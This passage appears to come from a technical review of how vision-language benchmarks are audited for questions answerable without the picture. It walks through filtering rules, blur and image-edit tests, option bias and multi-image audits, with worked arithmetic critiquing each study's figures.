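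On MicroVQA, the cleaned scores are close to the 20% that guessing would give, but this does not prove that the models can't interpret microscope images. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the picture, so a model that gives the same answers with the picture will score zero. The cleaned set therefore penalises any reliance on the wording, even where the wording is a reasonable guide. Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to remain in the set, since a model that chooses the correct answer is marked wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

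### Sound questions lost to lucky guesses

B-Clean does not distinguish correct blind answers that a model worked out from lucky guesses. Suppose three models guess independently on four-option questions that nobody can answer without the pictures. A question survives only if all three guess wrong, which has a probability of (3/4)³, or 42%. The filter would therefore remove 58% of the questions, although all of them are sound. It would remove 49% with five options and 27% with ten. Adding models to the comparison increases the loss, and with ten models and four options the filter would remove 94%.

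The three quarters of MMMU-Pro that B-Clean removed may therefore include sound questions. If the filter caught every flawed question and 42% of the sound ones survived, the 428 survivors represent about 1,014 sound questions, or 59% of the benchmark. If the three models always made the same guess, 75% of the sound questions would survive, and the survivors would represent only about 33% of the benchmark. The flawed share would then be between 41% and 67%, which is high but below the 75% that B-Clean removed.

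Asking each model the same question several times reduces the role of luck. In *MMGist*, by Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each answered 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the pictures. The researchers removed the 9,465 questions (40.7%) with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

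The next table compares this rule with the others by the share of sound four-option questions that each filter would remove if all its models guessed independently. A model might make a new guess each time it sees a question or repeat its first one.

| Filter | Rule for removing a question | Fresh guesses | One fixed guess per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | At least 3 of 8 models right | 32% | 32% |
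| MMMU-Pro | At least 3 of 4 models right in more than 5 of 10 tries | under 0.01% | 5% |
| B-Clean | At least 1 of 3 models right | 58% | 58% |
| MMGist | Average above 50% for 5 models with 8 tries each | 0.02% | 10% |

Repeated sampling prevents almost all the losses of sound questions if each guess is independent, but not if a model has a fixed preference, such as always choosing the longest option. If all the models share that preference, each of these filters removes 25% of the sound questions. Shuffling the options before each try would help with preferences for a letter or position, but not for particular words.

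A stricter rule for removal also keeps more flawed questions. If a question's wording rules out two of the four options and the models guess between the other two, B-Clean would remove the question 88% of the time, while MMGist's rule would remove it about 44% of the time. MMMU-Pro keeps a question even if two of its four models answer it correctly every time. The best rule depends on whether the designer would rather lose good questions or keep some bad ones.

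Yuan and colleagues found an average text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The MMMU figure includes correct guesses, so the share of questions the models could answer without either pictures or guessing is lower. If every question had four options and the models guessed at random when they couldn't answer, that share was about 35%, since 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65 is 0.51. Still, the average for these five smaller models is higher than GeminiPro's 42.9% in 2024. The newer models may have more knowledge, or their training data may have included the questions. In either case, filtering out questions that can be answered without pictures needs to be repeated as models change.

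MMGist then drops questions that 12 vision-language models answer correctly more than 90% of the time with the picture, because they no longer help to compare models. Finally, reviewers remove questions with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. All the models got the same 695 original questions wrong, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of them. The finished benchmark has 7,262 questions. It keeps 15.7% of the MMMU questions, though some of the others were removed only because they were easy.

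The ranking of 27 models on MMGist has a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on the original pool. Blind answers, easy questions and errors had therefore raised the average score without much changing the ranking. But the models range from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about the order of models that are nearly equal.

### Questions answered correctly both ways

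Suppose a question describes a heavy smoker who is coughing blood and asks what the X-ray shows. A model might answer "lung tumour" from the description alone. When it also receives the X-ray, it might give the same answer because it found the tumour there or because it ignored the X-ray. Its answer and its blind accuracy are the same in both cases, so neither shows whether it used the X-ray.

A model's accuracies with and without pictures limit the share of questions it could have answered correctly only with the picture. If it scores 80% with pictures and 60% without, that share is between 20% and 40%. It was right both ways on another 40% to 60% of the questions, and we can't tell from the scores whether the picture contributed to those answers. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use the pictures.

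In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the reply with the picture as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing. They set aside cases where the model answered confidently both times but differently.

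They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal vectors while the picture was present. To keep the classifiers from just learning the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for pairs in which the picture was the same but the label changed. The table shows the classifiers' percentage accuracy, where chance is 50%, alongside that of a classifier that used only the words of the replies.

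| Model and benchmark | Internal vectors | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The vectors contain some information about the label beyond what the words provide, most clearly on VQA-RAD. But the label does not show whether the model used the picture. A model that answers from the description and then confirms its answer in the X-ray gets the same label as one that ignores the X-ray. The classifier may instead detect how confident the model would be without the picture, since that largely determines whether it declines to answer.

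Ben-Levi and colleagues also report accuracies of up to 98% for a classifier that uses the difference between a model's internal vectors with and without the picture. This result is harder to interpret because the vectors without the picture probably come from the blind reply, which would give the classifier access to the reply that determined the label.

The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, the text leads it to represent a picture that isn't there, and it answers from that. They base this partly on the benchmarks' differences. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD needed the picture, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's wording helps a model:

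log-probability of the right answer given the question − log-probability given only "What is the answer?"

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the wording typically makes the right answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and two thirds as likely on VQA-RAD.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis because they have not tested whether changing the internal vectors changes the answers. The distinction matters less for interpreting benchmark scores than for understanding the models. Without a picture, any accuracy above chance must come from the words or from memory, even if the model forms an internal representation of a picture before answering. Their mirage label requires the two answers to match but not to be correct, so many of the mirages on VQA-RAD may not have raised the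 score.

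## Testing whether the relevant part of the picture changes the answer

Removing the whole picture shows whether a model can answer without it, but not which part the model uses when the picture is present. A more precise test blurs only the part relevant to the question. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, ran this test on six open models. The blur hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

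### The sensitivity index

Zhang's program takes the main noun from a question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?", finds that object in the picture and blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index is then

VSI = sum over tokens of *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a token's probability as the next token of the answer with the original picture and *q* its probability with the blurred one. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cai and colleagues used as a training penalty. Zhang calls a question insensitive if its index is below 0.05.

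Suppose the blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and raises "no" from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.037, so the question counts as insensitive even though "no" has become twice as likely. If "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, the answer changes but the index is only 0.0008. A low index therefore means that the probabilities shifted little and, usually, that the answer stayed the same.

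Zhang tested whether the image encoders detected the blur by training a simple classifier on each encoder's output to tell blurred pictures from originals. The main comparison uses 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur.

| Model | Classifier accuracy, insensitive pictures | Classifier accuracy, sensitive pictures | Top token changed, insensitive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
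| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 89.3% | 2 of 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 88.5% | 5 of 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 88.9% | 7 of 83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 85.9% | 5 of 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 90.6% | 9 of 83 |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 87.6% | 7 of 83 |

The six models differed little, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL was no more sensitive than the smaller one. Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the classifier's accuracy and reports the result, 66 to 71 points, as the gap between what the encoder represents and what the model uses. But a classifier that guesses is right half the time, so the gap would be 50 points even if the encoder registered nothing and no answers changed. If the classifier recognised some blurs with certainty and guessed on the rest, an accuracy of 73.4% means it recognised only 47% of them. Detecting a blur also doesn't show that the encoder represented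 the spoon.

### Other reasons for an unchanged answer

The blur may be in the wrong place. About half the questions in POPE, one of the three main benchmarks, ask about objects that are absent from the picture. The object finder drew a box on more than 97% of POPE's pictures, so for most of the absent objects it must have chosen something else. The right answer to these questions is "no" before and after the blur, so a model that keeps answering "no" has made no mistake. 42% of POPE's questions counted as insensitive, and questions about absent objects could make up most of those. Separate figures for present and absent objects would show whether they do. On HallusionBench, which includes many charts, the finder failed on about 19% of the questions, and for those Zhang blurred the whole picture.

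Misplaced blurs could also explain why the models tended to be insensitive to the same questions. The average rank correlation between two models' indices was 0.40, which Zhang attributes to similarities in how their encoders were trained. But all six models received the same blurred pictures, so a blur that missed the object would have had no effect on any of them.

A weak blur is a less likely explanation. The questions ranked similarly at all three blur strengths Zhang tried. Zhang also tested covering patches of the picture instead of blurring them. On 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to 41.5% of the blurs and 42.0% of the covered patches. The cut-off matters more, since lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the share for blurs to 24.5%.

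When Zhang blurred the whole picture, only 6% of the questions remained insensitive, so the wording alone can't have determined the model's probabilities on most questions. The result also suggests that the surroundings often contained enough evidence for an answer, as when a bowl of soup makes a spoon likely. Zhang did not test this. Blurring everything except the relevant region would test it, and blurring an unrelated region of the same size would show how much blurring alone changes the probabilities.

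Qwen2.5-VL-7B also produced meaningless output, repeating a single stray token on 333 of 500 POPE questions. Zhang excluded these answers from the accuracy figure but included them in the index. The index may therefore be low simply because the model was about to produce the same stray token either way.

Answers that were insensitive to the relevant part of the picture were usually right. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the questions in its least sensitive fifth wrong and none in its most sensitive fifth. But on MMVP, which tests visual details, it got 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. A low sensitivity index therefore doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer.

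### Edits that change the right answer

Giving the same answer is harder to justify when the picture has been altered so that the correct answer changes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures from Vo and colleagues' test of familiar things, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer to both pictures. When the instruction "Count the legs of this animal" replaced the question, it did so in 120 of 132 pairs.

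This test needs no object finder, and the wording can't favour the new answer. But as with the five-legged puma, the model may have disregarded the extra leg or miscounted. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the count from the model's internal vectors at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the remembered count, a classifier for at least one middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%. With so many layers, a count that fits neither picture might sometimes pass 50% too, so it would help to know how often that happens.

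Zhou and colleagues then ran the smaller model on the ordinary picture but replaced the internal vector of the prompt's last token with the one from the altered picture. Replacing it in the early and middle layers had little effect, but at layer 27 of 36 the effect on the log-odds of the new count against the old one rose from 0.067 to 0.223, and it ended at 0.301. They conclude that the visual evidence affects the answer only late in the calculation. But after an early replacement, the remaining layers can still get information about the ordinary picture from its visual tokens, so we would expect a small effect even from a model that uses pictures well.

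The final figure, 0.301, is the whole average effect of the edit, because replacing the vector after the last layer gives exactly the output for the altered picture. This effect multiplies the odds of the true count by only 1.35, far too little to overturn a confident answer.

Zhou and colleagues also blurred whole pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines disappeared. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer at every step on 32.2% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 28.7% and LLaVA-v1.6-7B on 48.1%. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't see the object would produce much the same figures. It would keep its original "no" answers, most of them correct, and change its "yes" answers to "no". Answering "no" is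 reasonable when the picture is blurred, so these unchanged answers don't show that a model failed to use the clear picture.

### Choosing an option without the question

A model can also take the opposite shortcut and answer from the picture and the options without using the question. For example, it can choose the only option that describes something visible. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, call this the Easy-Options Bias. They tested five models on MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that models could answer from text alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the original options and with harder ones the researchers generated.

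| Model | Original, with question | Original, no question | Harder, with question | Harder, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.3 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 32.5 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 56.3 | 47.0 | 48.3 | 31.1 |
| ViLA-3B | 40.5 | 39.6 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 49.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

ViLA-3B did almost as well without the original questions as with them. Some of the answers it gave without them may be sensible, because if the options are full statements about the picture and only one is true, the question isn't needed to choose it.

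The researchers' headline figure, that 78.6% of MMStar questions are biased, overstates the problem. They count a question as biased if at least one of the five models picks the right answer without seeing the question. Five models guessing independently among four options would do this for 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76.3%, of questions. The finding that all five models were right on 13.7% of the questions is stronger evidence, since independent guessing would produce about 0.1%.

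Their remedy, GroundAttack, writes new wrong options in three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the picture.
2. The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives the description, the question and the right answer, and writes 128 wrong options.
3. A program sorts these into four groups by meaning. From each group, an image-text matching model picks the option that best fits the picture.

The new questions have five options, so chance accuracy falls from about 25% to 20%. Without the question, the models' average accuracy fell from 42.3% to 28.7%, which roughly halves their margin over chance, from about 17 points to 9. The researchers say the models now behave as if guessing, partly because all five were right on 3.2% of the new questions, the share the researchers expected from chance. But five models guessing among five options would all be right only (1/5)⁵, or 0.032%, of the time, a hundred times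 less often, so the bias has shrunk but not disappeared.

No one checked the new options in a human study either. Options picked because they best fit the picture tend to be true of it, and some may also be correct answers to the question. That would lower accuracy when the question is shown, for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

### Dividing questions by the inputs they need

Replacing the picture, the question or both with those from other items shows which input a benchmark depends on. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, did this on 23 benchmarks, leaving the answer options in place. They prefer swapping to blank inputs, which are unlike anything a model normally receives. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a majority vote among three models on four of the benchmarks. The last column is the score with both inputs minus the better single-input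 score.

| Benchmark | Both inputs | Question only | Picture only | Neither | Gain from having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 80 | 34 | 70 | 28 | 10 |
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 | 7 |

Madaan and colleagues found only four benchmarks that needed both the picture and the question overall: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. On POPE, models score near chance when given either one alone. Models can often answer AI2D from the question alone, and they can answer MMBench from the picture alone even more often.

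They conclude that benchmarks built to prevent text shortcuts, including MMBench, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, have gained picture-only shortcuts. These benchmarks clearly contain such shortcuts, but the study compares different benchmarks, not the same one before and after filtering, so it can't show that the filtering introduced them. A filter that checks only for text shortcuts may have left in picture-only shortcuts that were already there.

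Averaging across question types can also hide text shortcuts. On the COCO questions about relative location, the models scored 54% with only the question and 32% with neither input. On the counting questions, they scored 4% with only the question and 22% with neither. These differences largely cancel out in the average, so the whole set appears free of text shortcuts.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, therefore classify individual items. Their method, SRCoD, combines an estimate of where an item's evidence lies with many models' answers under four conditions. From these it estimates the probability of a right answer with neither input (*n*), the picture (*v*), the text (*t*) and both (*b*), and calculates four scores:

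- Either input is enough: min(*v*, *t*) − *n*
- The picture is enough: *v* − max(*t*, *n*)
- The text is enough: *t* − max(*v*, *n*)
- The item needs both: *b* − max(*v*, *t*)

If the probabilities are 25%, 30%, 35% and 85%, the scores are 5, −5, 5 and 50 points, so the item needs both the question and the picture. One real item pairs a question about the capital of Wyoming with a map that highlights Wyoming. SRCoD places it in the first group because both the question and the map identify the state.

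People labelled 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks after trying them with one input at a time. SRCoD agreed with their labels on 61.3% of the items on average, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method and 25% for random choice. That agreement is too low to delete questions without a human check. The researchers also warn that models that interpret molecular diagrams poorly can make an item seem to need both inputs when it doesn't.

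### Questions with several images

A question with several images may need only one of them. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 benchmarks, using filters, two commercial models and human reviewers. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and another 3.0% could be answered from the text alone. Two reviewers agreed with the audit on 82.6% of a sample, about as often as they agreed with each other.

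The researchers then turned all the images grey, all but one, or none, and calculated

recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

The ratio is the accuracy gained from one image divided by the accuracy gained from all of them. A model that scores 40% with no images, 47% with one and 80% with all has a ratio of 7/40, or 0.18. The median ratio for 23 open models was also 0.18 on the items that passed the audit, but 0.78 on the rejected items, which is good evidence that the audit separated the two kinds of item.

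Models may rely on one image even when they need several. On the items that passed, 75% to 85% of three models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when it saw only one of the images. A wrong option chosen at random would have matched 46% to 53% of the time, because each item has several images and so several possible answers to match. After Cho and colleagues excluded answers that the models also gave with no images, the match rate was 66% to 69%, compared with 46% to 52% by chance. Relying on a single image does seem to cause wrong answers, but less often than the first figures suggest.

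The finished benchmark has about 18,700 items. On a hard subset of 400, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. With so few items, the order of the last two could easily be due to chance.

### One question through all the checks

Suppose a photograph shows an ostrich beside a tree. The question is "How many legs does this animal have?", the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model correctly answers 2.

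| Check | If the model still answers 2 | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the picture | It guessed, or the wording and options favour 2 | The picture matters, perhaps only for identifying the animal |
| Blur the legs | It may remember that ostriches have two, or the blur may have missed them | The legs matter, if blurring the tree has less effect |
| Add a third leg | It relied on memory or miscounted | An answer of 3 suggests that it counted the legs |
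| Withhold the question | The picture and options are enough, or it guessed | The model needs the question |
| Withhold both | It may simply prefer that option | It has no fixed preference for 2 |

If the model is right only when it has both the picture and the question, even with the options reordered, the item needs both. It may still not test counting, because the model could recognise the ostrich and recall how many legs ostriches have. Only editing the picture to give the ostrich a third leg would expose this.

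To test whether a model uses several images, the tester could add a photograph of a dog, ask how many legs the two animals have together, and offer 2, 4, 6 and 8. The right answer is 6. If the model answers 4 both when the ostrich is greyed out and when both photographs are visible, it may have counted only the dog's legs. If it answers 6, the tester could add a third leg to the ostrich, which makes the right answer 7, and add 7 to the options. This would help to show whether the model counted the legs or remembered how many each animal usually has.
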